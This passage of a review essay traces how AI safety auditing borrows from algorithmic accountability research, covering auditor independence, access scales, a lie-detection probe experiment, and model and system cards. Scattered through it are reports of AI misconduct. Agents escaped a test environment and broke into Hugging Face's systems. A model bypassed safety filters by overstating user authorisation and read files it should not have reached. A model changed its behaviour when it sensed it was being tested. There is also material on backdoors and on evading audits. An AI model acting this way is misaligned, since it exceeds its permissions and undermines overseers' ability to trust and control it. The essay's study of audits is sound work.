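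| Uninvited auditors | Treats them as essential, and wants to protect them from legal threats | Proposes legal protection for good-faith research, but builds its main audits on access from the company |
| Choice of target | Adds complaints and incident reports as ways to direct auditors to likely harm | Starts with the most capable developers; embedded assessors work within a scope agreed with the company |
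| Payment | Recommends a central fund or an auditor chosen by a regulator | Requires disclosure and seeks alternatives; METR and Transluce accept no fees |
| Confidentiality | Treats nondisclosure agreements as a threat and wants the law to require publication | Accepts some secrecy, and adds the right to say how redactions affected a conclusion |
| Deception by the audited company | Notes the danger of managers screening evidence, and studies unannounced inspections, but has no scale of confidence | Adds the AI Assurance Levels, whose top level would rule out serious deception |

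The largest difference between the two fields is the treatment of uninvited auditors. Raji and colleagues described how Facebook sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers who were studying its advertising, and how Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action. Assessors invited to work at OpenAI face no such threat while they keep to the agreement. But a company that opposes scrutiny will not invite assessors, so uninvited auditors may be the only kind available.

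Accountability researchers also worried more about the market for audits. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) describes how traditional auditing firms, standard-setting, share prices and venture capital are shaping the field, and urges researchers to consider whose vision of auditing they support. Brundage and colleagues want both for-profit and nonprofit auditors, because they doubt that governments alone will have enough expertise. Their rules on conflicts of interest are meant to make such a market trustworthy, but don't give people harmed by AI any say in what auditors examine.

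AI safety research has more developed ideas about confidentiality than accountability research does. Many accountability researchers could assume that the public ought to see an audit of hiring software or a criminal risk score. Full publication is harder to defend when a report would explain how to steal or misuse a model. Giving auditors the right to disclose that a company removed evidence is a practical compromise, and would have improved the HireVue audit too.

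### Verdict on the four tests

Algorithmic accountability research proposed substantially the same rules on auditors' conflicts of interest before AI safety did. That work was available to AI safety researchers, who credited it, so the rules are a credited adaptation rather than a reinvention. Both fields drew on earlier rules from accountancy.

The oversight board is harder to classify. It passes the first three tests, and Brundage and colleagues don't specifically credit Raji and colleagues for it. But they cite the 2022 paper elsewhere, so they almost certainly knew of it. Reinvention would require that they hadn't learned of the idea from that paper, so "under-credited adaptation" is a better description.

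The assurance levels and embedded assessors fail the first test for reinvention because neither *Outsider Oversight* nor the 2022 field scan contains a scale of confidence in an audit's conclusions or a plan to place independent evaluators inside AI companies. Accountants already distinguish degrees of assurance, and bank supervisors already work on site, but applying these ideas to frontier developers seems to be the safety community's own contribution.

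The publication terms that evaluators negotiated with the companies are the best candidate for reinvention. HireVue's critics had already shown what goes wrong when the audited company controls the report, and Raji and colleagues had warned against letting companies review reports before publication. Transluce deals with the same problem in its announcement without mentioning this work, though few people expect an announcement to include a literature review. The evaluators may have rediscovered the problem, but their answer is at least partly new, because Transluce's right to explain the effect of redactions goes beyond the earlier warnings.

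## Levels of access

Even an independent auditor may learn very little if a company only lets them type questions into a chatbot. Accountability researchers were comparing kinds of access by 2014, and safety researchers have published several scales of access since 2022. Most of these scales use the same three terms. Black-box access covers only a system's inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities a language model assigns to possible next words. White-box access extends to the model's weights and its activations, which are the numbers it computes on the way to an answer.

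### Five designs for outsiders

Sandvig and colleagues did not expect much help from the platforms they wanted to study. In *Auditing Algorithms* they compared five ways of investigating one:

- In a code audit, researchers obtain the algorithm and read it.
- In a noninvasive user audit, they ask ordinary users what they did and saw, usually in a survey.
- In a scraping audit, a program sends the platform repeated queries and records the replies.
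- In a sock puppet audit, programs pose as users, with invented accounts that differ in the trait under study.
- In a crowdsourced audit, researchers recruit many real people to do the testing.

The code audit offers the deepest access, but Sandvig and colleagues argued that a platform's code reveals little without the data it runs on, that companies guard it as a trade secret, and that publishing it would help spammers. Surveys depend on people's memories, and the researcher can't change one trait while holding the others fixed. Scraping and sock puppets give the researcher more control but may break a site's terms of use, which at the time carried a legal risk in the United States. Crowdsourcing uses real people's accounts instead of invented ones, and Sandvig and colleagues thought it the most promising of the five methods.

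All of these designs except the code audit would count as black-box access or less on a modern scale, yet they produce different evidence and don't form a single ranking. A scraper collects the results an anonymous visitor would see, whereas recruited users see results the platform has tailored to their own histories. An auditor looking for discrimination would lose important evidence by treating the two as the same level of access.

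### Seven levels for an invited auditor

*Towards Algorithm Auditing* (Koshiyama et al., 2021) ranks the access a company can give an auditor on seven levels. At the lowest, process access, the auditor can examine how the company built and manages the system but can't run it. At the second, the auditor can query the model. The third adds the data used to train and validate it, and the fourth adds the real outcomes to compare with the model's predictions. The fifth adds control over the model's parameters, and the sixth adds knowledge of the objective it was trained to meet. At the seventh, white-box access, the auditor knows roughly what the developer knows.

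The fourth level, access to outcomes, is easy to overlook. ProPublica could check the COMPAS scores for racial bias only because it found out which defendants were later charged with new crimes. Nobody can calculate a false positive rate from the scores or the model's weights alone.

The 2014 and 2021 papers differ partly because "audit" means something different in each. *Addressing the regulatory gap* contrasts Koshiyama and co-authors' technical notion of verification and compliance with Sandvig and colleagues' targeted test of one aspect of a system. A compliance auditor works with the company and needs to know what access it will grant, whereas a researcher running a targeted test may have to do without any such access.

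### Access by law

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 gives some outsiders a legal right to data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each of these services must also undergo an independent audit at least once a year, and the auditor's opinion is either positive, positive with comments, or negative.

A separate part of the law, Article 40, lets researchers request data from a platform by applying to a national regulator. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. Their project must concern systemic risks in the EU. If the regulator approves, the platform has to provide the data, but it can ask for changes to the request if it doesn't hold the data, or if disclosure would seriously endanger security or confidential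 information such as trade secrets.

The detailed rules for this procedure took effect on 29 October 2025, so 2026 was the first full year in which researchers could apply for data that platforms don't publish. A lighter procedure covers public data and is also open to nonprofit groups. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the platform X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers who sought public data.

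Access under the DSA doesn't fit neatly on a scale from black-box to white-box. A researcher might receive records of what a recommendation system showed to millions of people without any access to the model itself. For questions about harm to society, those records could be more useful than the model's weights.

The EU's AI Act has no equivalent. *Addressing the regulatory gap* criticized a draft of the act for giving researchers and civil society no access to data, and called for a right to access data and models, at least for high-risk systems. Developers of general-purpose models can sign a code of practice that promises external evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what this means in practice. That vagueness was one reason for the newest safety scale.

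### From controlled release to access levels

Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) described a way to release AI systems safely, between publishing a model's weights and keeping the model private. The developer lets people use the model through an interface that controls what they can do with it. The main purpose was to prevent misuse, but the same interface could serve people who want to inspect the model. Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager took up that possibility in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), which found that the access outside researchers need depends on the kind of research.

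Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, turned the subject into an argument about auditors. As far as the public knew, outside audits of the leading models had all been black-box. Casper and colleagues gave several reasons why this was too little:

- The possible inputs are so numerous that testers can only sample them, and may miss the rare ones that cause failures.
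- A tester can't examine the parts separately, for example to learn whether a model is harmless or merely has a good filter in front of it.
- A developer who knows the tests can correct the model's answers on them and leave the fault in place.
- When a language model explains its own decisions, its explanation often doesn't match how it reached them.

One example is a chatbot that may slant its answers to suit users' politics. A black-box auditor can compare its replies to people who call themselves conservative or liberal, but can't test every conversation. A white-box auditor can train a classifier to predict the user's declared politics from the model's activations. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to those politics. This is stronger evidence than a set of even-handed replies, though a better classifier might still succeed.

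The paper also introduces its own category, outside-the-box access, which is information about the system: source code, documentation, training data, deployment details, and the developer's own test results. Casper and colleagues think this helps auditors choose useful tests and trace a fault to the decision that caused it.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) has nearly the opposite emphasis. Cen and Alur argued that black-box access should be the minimum any auditor gets, noting that it produces concrete evidence about the particular system under audit and works regardless of the system's internals. The two papers are compatible, since a minimum can be necessary without being sufficient. But Cen and Alur also wrote that results from black-box audits are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. This is true only if the company answers the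 auditor's queries honestly and the system doesn't behave differently under test.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates access to the model from two other things evaluators need, information about the model and time to test it. It combines these into three access levels, abbreviated AL, which are easy to confuse with the AI Assurance Levels that grade confidence in an audit's conclusions.

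- At AL1 evaluators can query the model before release. They can also query earlier versions, versions without training to refuse harmful requests, and versions with the safety filters switched off, and they can read the model's written reasoning. They get basic information such as the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model.
- AL2 adds output probabilities, the responses of the safety filters, and fine-tuning, in which evaluators train the model further on examples of their choice. The developer also describes its own tests in detail.
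- AL3 adds activations and gradients, which show how a small change inside the model would alter its output. Evaluators also receive full internal reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data.

Charnock and colleagues matched these levels to three standards in the EU code: best practice, the state of the art, and "more innovative" methods. They thought the leading companies could clearly provide AL2. Under the code, 20 business days is enough for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had about a week. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model. The embedded assessments that began at Anthropic and OpenAI later that year may have changed that.

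### What the later scales cite

Casper and colleagues credit their black, grey and white categories to software testing, citing a 2012 comparison of testing techniques. They credit *Outsider Oversight*, by Raji and colleagues, for the point that auditors' level of access is a common weakness of algorithm audits. So at least one of the five papers on access cited in *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges accountability research.

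The older access scales get less credit. Casper and colleagues don't cite Sandvig and colleagues, and they cite a 2022 article on algorithm auditing by Koshiyama and two others only as one of 27 works showing that outside evaluation is becoming important. Charnock and colleagues take the three categories from Casper, who is also one of their co-authors. They cite Shevlane, as well as Bucknall and Trager, but nothing by Sandvig, Koshiyama or Raji. A reader who follows the citations from the 2026 scale will reach accountability research only at the second step.

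The table sets the four scales side by side. A dash means that a scale has no category for that kind of access.

| What the auditor can use | Sandvig and colleagues, 2014 | Koshiyama and co-authors, 2021 | Casper and colleagues, 2024 | Charnock and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users' own accounts | Noninvasive user audit | – | – | – |
| Queries and outputs | Scraping, sock puppet and crowdsourced audits | Level 2, model access | Black-box | AL1 |
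| Some internal information or control | – | Levels 5 and 6 | Grey-box | AL2 |
| Full internal detail | Code audit | Level 7, white-box | White-box | AL3 |
| Documents and methods | – | Level 1, process access | Outside-the-box | Some at each level |
| Training data | – | Level 3, input access | Outside-the-box | Topics at AL1, contents at AL3 |
| Real outcomes to compare with predictions | – | Level 4, output access | – | – |
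| Time | – | – | – | 20 business days or more |

Even when two scales use the same term, they may define it differently. Casper and colleagues say fine-tuning requires white-box access or an interface close to it, while Charnock and colleagues class fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box. If an audit report mentions only "grey-box access", readers can't tell whether the auditors could use fine-tuning, one of the most useful techniques. A list of what the auditors could do would be clearer.

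### An experiment on three kinds of audit

All these scales are based on the assumption that deeper access improves audits. Goyal and colleagues tested this in November 2026 by varying the auditor's access to the model, number of queries, and computing power together. The auditor in each test was a small neural network called a probe, and they used its size as the measure of computing power. They ran every combination of the three resources 64 times.

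The first test was a fairness audit. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data, each with five inputs, one of which marked membership of a group. During training they rewarded or penalised unequal treatment, to get classifiers with a wide range of biases. The probe had to estimate the gap between the groups' average predictions,

gap = | average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0 |.

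If a classifier accepts 60% of one group and 45% of the other, the gap is 0.15. Raising the number of queries, which ran from 4 to 100, reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for probes with at least 10,000 parameters. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. Seeing inside the classifier reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03, which makes sense because the gap is a property of the outputs, and the auditor can already see those. The benefit of computing power may partly depend on the method, since an auditor could also estimate the gap without a neural network by subtracting one group's average from the other's.

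For the second test, Goyal and colleagues trained another 1,500 classifiers and imagined a developer who cheats by reporting the classifier's answer to a different input from the one asked about. A lender, for example, might be asked how its software would treat one applicant and give the decision on another. The probe had to distinguish these false answers from honest ones. Its score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen false answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

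With only the classifier's yes-or-no answer, the probe scored about 0.50 regardless of the number of queries. Access to the classifier's raw score, before rounding to yes or no, added 0.08 on average. The hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. Using more than about 100 queries per model brought little further improvement, and larger probes rarely helped.

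These gains add up to an average of only about 0.69, although that average includes auditors who had made a single query. The result also depends on how well the developer cheats, since a clumsy cheat can be caught with much less access than a careful one. In the main test, the developer substituted an input on which the classifier was about equally confident. When Goyal and colleagues instead swapped in the nearest input that got the opposite answer, a simpler trick, auditors could detect it almost every time from the raw score alone.

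The third test used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters: Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen. A user asked each model whether a simple statement was true, such as that Bishkek is the name of a city. A hidden instruction told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The probe received the question and the reply, but not the instruction, and had to identify the lies.

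Access mattered most here too, but nearly all the benefit came from the hidden layer nearest the output. Access to that layer added 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. Going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts added about 0.17 without access to hidden layers and 0.06 with it.

### The exchange rate between access and data

Goyal and colleagues describe the trade-off between resources with level curves, which join combinations of resources that make an audit equally good. If a curve connects a point with little access and much data to one with more access and less data, an auditor can exchange access for data or data for access. The following scores for the largest probe are enough to identify a few points on these curves.

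| Model | 3,000 transcripts, output probabilities only | 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 180 transcripts, one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.884 |
| Gemma | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.952 |
| Llama | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.952 |
| Qwen | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.987 |

For Mistral, an auditor with 3,000 transcripts and the output probabilities scores 0.883. An auditor who also has access to one hidden layer needs only 180 transcripts, about a seventeenth as many, to score 0.884. If the company refused to reveal the layer, it could in principle make up for this by supplying the other 2,820 transcripts.

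That bargain would fail for Llama and Qwen. On both, 100 transcripts with a hidden layer beat 3,000 without one, so extra transcripts couldn't make up for the missing layer within the range Goyal and colleagues tested. They treat Mistral as the exception, but Gemma gives much the same result at this probe size, with a saving of about thirtyfold. The exchange rate between transcripts and access evidently varies too much between models for a regulator to write it into a rule.

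The data in this experiment are also unusual because every transcript is labeled as a lie or an honest answer. This labeling was possible because the researchers knew what each model said under neutral conditions. A real auditor seldom has thousands of confirmed lies to learn from. But the larger sets mostly repeated the same few hundred statements with different replies, so more varied data might have helped more than the table suggests.

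Goyal and colleagues found a more serious problem when they tested the probes on unfamiliar kinds of lie. With the most data and the deepest access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one setting, the user announced a harmful purpose and the model picked a different answer from the one it gave under neutral conditions. Deeper access made the probes for Llama and Mistral worse at detecting these lies. Llama's score fell from 0.57 with output probabilities to 0.49 with every layer, and Mistral's fell from 0.56 to 0.47. The extra detail probably let the probes specialise in the lies they had trained on. Deeper access may therefore mislead an auditor who expects one form of deception when the model uses another.

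### Whether safety needs its own scale

The experiment seems to support a separate scale for each field, since data and computing power mattered more for fairness and access mattered more for lie detection.

The cheating test doesn't fit that division. Accountability researchers have long worried that a company might give false answers to a fairness auditor, which they call fairwashing, and black-box access proved worthless in this test. The access an auditor needs depends on the question. Outputs are enough to measure how a system treats two groups, provided the outputs are genuine. To check that they are genuine, the auditor needs more access, whether the audit concerns loans or weapons. Goyal and colleagues also used the same levels of access for both classifier tests, and nearly the same ones for the language models. This shared scale worked well, with different tasks requiring different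 levels.

Charnock and colleagues would object to reading too much into the exchange rate, since they write that the different aspects of access don't appear to substitute for one another. Their example is a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. Suppose a backdoor opens on one query in a billion. An auditor who sends 3,000 random queries has about three chances in a million of finding it, and sending 30,000 raises that only to about three in 100,000. Lies were common in the transcripts that Goyal and colleagues used, so training the probe on more transcripts improved it. Data can replace access when a fault shows up often in the outputs, but many safety researchers are looking for rare faults.

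Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that output probabilities can partly make up for a short evaluation, because the evaluator can read them directly instead of estimating them from many samples. Their objection is therefore best understood as a warning that no amount of one resource can fully replace another.

### What the safety scales add and leave out

AI safety's clearest additions concern what auditors may do to a model. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, which has no equivalent in a score that predicts reoffending, so a refusal doesn't show that the model lacks a dangerous ability. Testers can ask the company for a version that never had this training, or remove the refusals themselves by fine-tuning the model. Casper and colleagues report that fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can almost entirely undo a language model's safety training. A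 company that sells fine-tuning to its customers, or whose weights might leak, needs to know how its model would behave without the refusals.

Safety researchers have also thought harder about how to give access without losing control of the model. Casper and colleagues describe three approaches:

- An interface can run the auditor's analyses on the company's own servers, so that the weights never leave. The auditor might first develop the tests on a mock version of the model.
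- The auditor can work on site in a secure room, as inspectors of nuclear facilities do. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 such inspectors.
- Contracts and professional rules can bind the auditor to secrecy, as they do in finance.

None of these is completely secure. A clever user can reconstruct part of a model from some outputs that look harmless. Casper and colleagues admit that nobody has yet designed an interface that is flexible, comprehensive and secure. They also observe that AI companies regularly recruit researchers from one another, so a company's staff may be more likely than an auditor to take its secrets to a competitor.

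The safety scales cover much less of what happens after release. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose how they configure a deployed model and what kinds of incident they track. Neither disclosure would show what people asked the model to do, what it did, or who was harmed. Casper and colleagues mention "deployment details" but don't specify whether these include such records. Goyal and colleagues suggest deployment logs, internal documents, and the length of the audit as further resources to test.

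None of the levels of model access includes records of what AI agents have done, and an investigation in August 2026 shows why investigators need them. OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only outside investigation consisted of three METR researchers spending six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, so the investigation would rank below AL1 for access to that model. But querying the model afterwards would at best have shown what it might do again. To learn what the agents had done, investigators need records of their actions.

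Charnock and colleagues' scale also leaves out the people affected. Sandvig and colleagues' crowdsourced design made ordinary users part of the audit, and Koshiyama and co-authors' fourth level called for real outcomes. An evaluator with full access to the weights of a model that screens job applicants still couldn't tell how often recruiters overrule it, or whom they turned away. The omission is reasonable in a paper about dangerous capabilities, which evaluators want to find before anyone is harmed. It becomes a fault if regulators adopt a scale built for tests before release as the general measure of auditors' access.

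### The access scales and the four tests

The black-, grey- and white-box categories come from software testing. Casper and colleagues acknowledge this source, and Koshiyama and co-authors' white-box level uses the same field's vocabulary. Casper and colleagues also credit nuclear inspection and finance for the ideas of secure rooms and confidentiality terms. They adapt the broader point that access limits what an audit can find, and credit *Outsider Oversight* for it.

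Testing model versions without safeguards fails the first test for reinvention, because none of the older scales includes anything like it. Fine-tuning is harder to classify, because Koshiyama and co-authors' fifth level already gave auditors control over a model's parameters. But safety researchers use that control differently, to bring out abilities that a developer has tried to suppress.

Outside-the-box access is the best candidate for reinvention. Casper and colleagues present it as a new concept, but Koshiyama and co-authors had already listed process access and training-data access as separate levels in a public paper three years earlier. Much of the substance is the same, and Casper and colleagues don't credit them for it. Casper and colleagues may not have come to the idea independently, though. They cite a related article by Koshiyama, as well as Raji and colleagues' 2020 framework,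 in which auditors collect this kind of document, so they knew the neighbouring literature and may have absorbed the idea without remembering where they met it.

The three-level scale by Charnock and colleagues looks more like obliteration by incorporation. It properly credits Casper and colleagues for the categories, but the older work goes uncited because their paper had mentioned it only in passing. Charnock and colleagues' separate treatment of time appears in neither of the earlier accountability scales and seems to be their own contribution.

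## Documentation from model cards to system cards and risk reports

An auditor with good access can examine a model directly, but everyone else has to rely on what the developer writes about it. Until 2018, machine learning had no standard format for this documentation. Between March and October of that year, researchers proposed at least three.

### Datasheets, FactSheets and model cards

In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed a form for documenting datasets and named it after the datasheets for electronic components. Its questions cover why the creators made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what others should use it for, and who distributes and maintains it. If the data describe people, the creators should say whether the data identify subpopulations, such as age groups, and how large each one is. Gebru and colleagues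 didn't want software to fill in the answers, because they intended the writing to make creators think about a dataset while they could still change it.

IBM's *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018) proposed documenting the finished service that a customer uses. A speech translation service, for example, may combine several models trained on many datasets, and it can be unsafe even if each part is safe. The proposal borrowed from the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer states that its product meets a standard and reports its own tests. A FactSheet covers purpose, basic performance, safety, security and lineage, which is the record of the data and model versions behind a service. Under the proposal, suppliers should break performance down by the categories that matter to customers, such as age group, region or gender. They could add results later but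 not remove old ones.

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed a one- or two-page record to accompany each released model. They presented it in January 2019 at the conference now called FAccT. Their main requirement is that developers report separately how well the model works for each relevant group, such as women or older people, and for intersections of groups, such as older women. They explain the need for intersections with a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The judges reasoned that the company could not be discriminating against Black women because it hired many women and many Black people, even though the women it hired were white and the Black people it hired were men.

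"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes a sample card for a smile detector that shows how an average can hide differences between groups. The detector missed men's smiles more often than women's, and when it reported a smile, it was wrong far more often about older men than about any other group. A second sample card covers a filter for abusive comments, whose first version did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian".

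The 2018 proposals are a small example of what Merton called multiples, discoveries that several people make independently, except that here the inventors credited one another. Arnold and colleagues posted their paper two months before model cards appeared, and a later version cites both model cards and datasheets. All three groups also pointed to precedents in older industries. Even reporting results separately for different groups of people had a precedent, since American regulators had required drug trials to do so by age, race and gender since 1998. Accountability researchers contributed by deciding what such a document should contain for machine learning.

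Mitchell and colleagues warned that a model card's accuracy depends on its author's honesty. They also intended model cards for models that had already passed a review of whether the likely benefits outweighed the risks. In AI safety, such documents came to serve as evidence in that review.

### How the form reached AI safety

The leading developers knew where the format came from. In its 2021 model card for CLIP, a system that matches images with text, OpenAI acknowledged the model card paper and followed its advice to report results by group. CLIP's accuracy at classifying gender in photographs ranged from 96.5% for white faces to 98.4% for Middle Eastern ones. In 2022 Meta used the name "system card" for an explanation of how Instagram ranks posts.

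The GPT-4 system card, which OpenAI published in March 2023, adapted the format to report on safety. In a footnote, OpenAI credited model cards and system cards as inspiration. In about 60 pages, it described what more than 50 outside experts had found when they tried to make the model misbehave, and summarised the Alignment Research Center's tests. Many examples compare answers from an early version with answers from the released version. The evidence on social bias was mostly qualitative, without error rates for each group. OpenAI ruled out some uses, such as decisions in law enforcement and asylum cases. But in the accompanying technical report, it withheld the model's size and details of its training data, citing competition and safety.

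Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, published in July 2023, also cites "Model Cards for Model Reporting" (2019), so the labs credited their source when they brought the format into AI safety. OpenAI looked at the whole system because usage policies and monitoring affect safety as well as the model does. "FactSheets" (Arnold et al., 2018) had made much the same argument for documenting services, but the footnote in the GPT-4 system card doesn't mention it.

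"Model card" once meant a short table of error rates by age and sex, but by 2025 the meaning had shifted. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) treats "model card", "system card" and "model report" as synonyms for a developer's public account of its safety testing. The documents have also grown longer. The card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra runs to 28,000 words, according to Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an index of 28 recent cards from nine companies.

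### A 2026 system card against the original template

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) is a good example of the current form. The two names refer to one model with different safeguards. The table compares the card with the nine sections of the original template.

| Section of the 2019 template | Counterpart in Anthropic's card | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
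| Model details | Developer, date, versions and a contact page | Kept, but the introduction omits the model's size and design |
| Intended use | Who may use each version, and a link to the policy on prohibited uses | Mostly replaced by rules against misuse |
| Factors (groups, instruments, surroundings) | Which version each test used, and with which safeguards | Groups of people replaced by versions of the model |
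| Metrics | A measure for each test | Kept, spread over the whole card |
| Evaluation data | Public benchmarks and Anthropic's own tests | Kept, spread over the whole card |
| Training data | Types of source, cleaning methods and the rules for the company's web crawler | Kept in brief, without the shares of different groups |
| Quantitative analyses (by group and intersection) | Results for dozens of tests, including a bias benchmark and two multilingual ones | Much expanded, but with no section on results by group of users |
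| Ethical considerations | Sections on child safety, mental health, political bias and elections | Expanded |
| Caveats and recommendations | Blind spots in the tests and doubts about their reliability | Kept, with more attention to the tests than to uses |

The bias benchmark uses questions about people from different social groups to measure whether the model relies on stereotypes. This tests how the model treats the people it is asked about, but Mitchell and colleagues also wanted to know which groups a model works badly for, so the benchmark can't replace results by group. The multilingual tests come closer, because each language corresponds to a group of speakers, and Anthropic acknowledges that the quality of Claude's output varies by language.

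Most of the card has no counterpart in the template. *EvalCards* (2025), a later proposal for reporting evaluations, notes that model cards have no dedicated structure for safety evaluations and risk assessments. Anthropic's first addition is a set of dangerous-capability tests. Anthropic concluded from these tests that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

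The alignment assessment, another addition, takes up 49 of the card's roughly 210 pages. Some of its evidence comes from monitoring the model's work inside Anthropic. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored cases, the model got around a safety filter or a broken permission check, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Anthropic also discloses that the model is less honest under pressure than its recent predecessors. Another 27 pages cover the model's welfare, and about three cover the bias benchmark.

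Outside evaluators are the third large addition. METR's test results were consistent with Anthropic's view that the model posed a low risk of speeding up AI research dangerously. Another tester saw the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it should not have reached. The next card, for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, also has a METR section, according to the outline in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

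Readers of a system card usually get these findings in the developer's words, which can contain errors. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview in April, and a day later it corrected its account of findings by Eleos AI Research to match the latest version of the evaluator's report. It also removed a quotation it had attributed to the wrong model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 likewise opens with a dated list of corrections, one of which adds credit for an outside contributor. These lists provide part of what Arnold and colleagues wanted from a permanent record, since readers can see what changed.

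Risk reports have a different origin, and they resemble an engineer's safety case more than a model card. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argues for a conclusion about the danger from its models, and it updates that argument in the system card for each new model. In the September card, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. Google DeepMind keeps the two kinds of document separate. In November 2025, it published a model card for Gemini 3 Pro and a separate report under its safety framework.

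### STREAM and the missing details of tests

A long report can still leave out what a reader needs to judge a test. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out a reporting standard for one kind of test, sets of questions about chemical and biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups:

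- the threat that the test relates to, and which scores would establish or rule out a dangerous ability;
- how the developer built and graded the test;
- how testers drew out the model's abilities, and which safeguards were on;
- the results, with their uncertainty;
- a comparison, usually with human experts;
- the conclusions, including what evidence would have overturned them and whether anyone disagreed.

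Some of STREAM's criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading, so at most 23 apply to any one test. If publishing a detail would help an attacker, the developer can show it to an independent body and publish that body's statement instead. McCaslin and colleagues cite Mitchell and co-authors, describe model cards as the "most widely adopted effort" of this kind, and also name reporting rules in clinical medicine as a precedent. Several of STREAM's criteria, such as measures of uncertainty and an account of the test data, are already in the 2019 model card template. But the people in a STREAM comparison are experts whose performance the model might match. STREAM has no criterion for whether the model works worse for some people than for others, and one would make little sense in a test of weapons knowledge.

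Reed and colleagues graded three reports from spring 2025 against the standard, choosing them because they were among the most detailed available. For most tests, two authors scored each criterion separately, then resolved their differences with the third. They sent the results to the companies for comment.

| Report | Most criteria met, at least partly, for any one test |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | 11 of 20 |
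| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports, and eight of those were fully met by at least one. No report met any of the other seven. For instance, no report gave a sample question or stated concretely what result would have proved its conclusion wrong.

OpenAI's report on o3 omitted context that would have changed what readers concluded about the model's risk. On a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, so o3 seemed no more dangerous. OpenAI had asked the models to pick a single correct answer. When the test's makers had the models find all the correct answers, which is harder, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI disclosed the answer format but did not discuss how it might affect the result. However, the test's makers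 published their recommended method only after the o3 report came out.

All three graders had helped write STREAM, and they applied it to reports published before it existed. The low marks are therefore weak evidence of carelessness, but better evidence that outsiders could not have checked these tests. Reed and colleagues picked unusually detailed reports, so the average report was probably worse.

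More recent cards have similar gaps. In the Mythos 5.2 card, Anthropic reported that in 43% of its automated behaviour audits, the model appeared to recognise that it was being tested and to let this influence a choice. cheema (2026) argues in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, so readers can't tell how far to discount the good results.

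### Audit cards

STREAM covers how a developer should describe a test, and *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) covers the circumstances around it. An audit card records who the auditors are, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and whether anyone reviewed their work. It can be a separate document or part of a system card. The paper's authors include Stephen Casper and several people who came through a training programme for AI safety researchers.

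Their proposal gives more explicit credit than most others in the field. They compare it to model cards, citing Mitchell and co-authors, and derive its contents from 25 earlier works, including *Datasheets for Datasets*, *Who Audits the Auditors?* and the 2020 framework for internal audits. They cite mainly accountability research for the fields on how auditors are selected and paid.

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on advanced models, published between 2023 and early 2025, giving 0 for no information on a subject, 1 for a little and 2 for a full account. The average score was 0.86. Scores were highest for limitations (1.30) and what the evaluators had tested (1.25). They were lowest for access and resources (0.35) and how evaluators were chosen and paid (0.15). On this last subject, 17 of the 20 reports gave no information.

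That last figure slightly overstates the problem, because many of the 20 were developers' reports on their own tests, where readers could guess who paid the testers. But evaluations by METR, Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute also scored zero, and the omission matters more there because readers may assume an outside evaluator is independent. The 2026 agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI, whose terms the evaluators published, improve on nearly everything in this sample.

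### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

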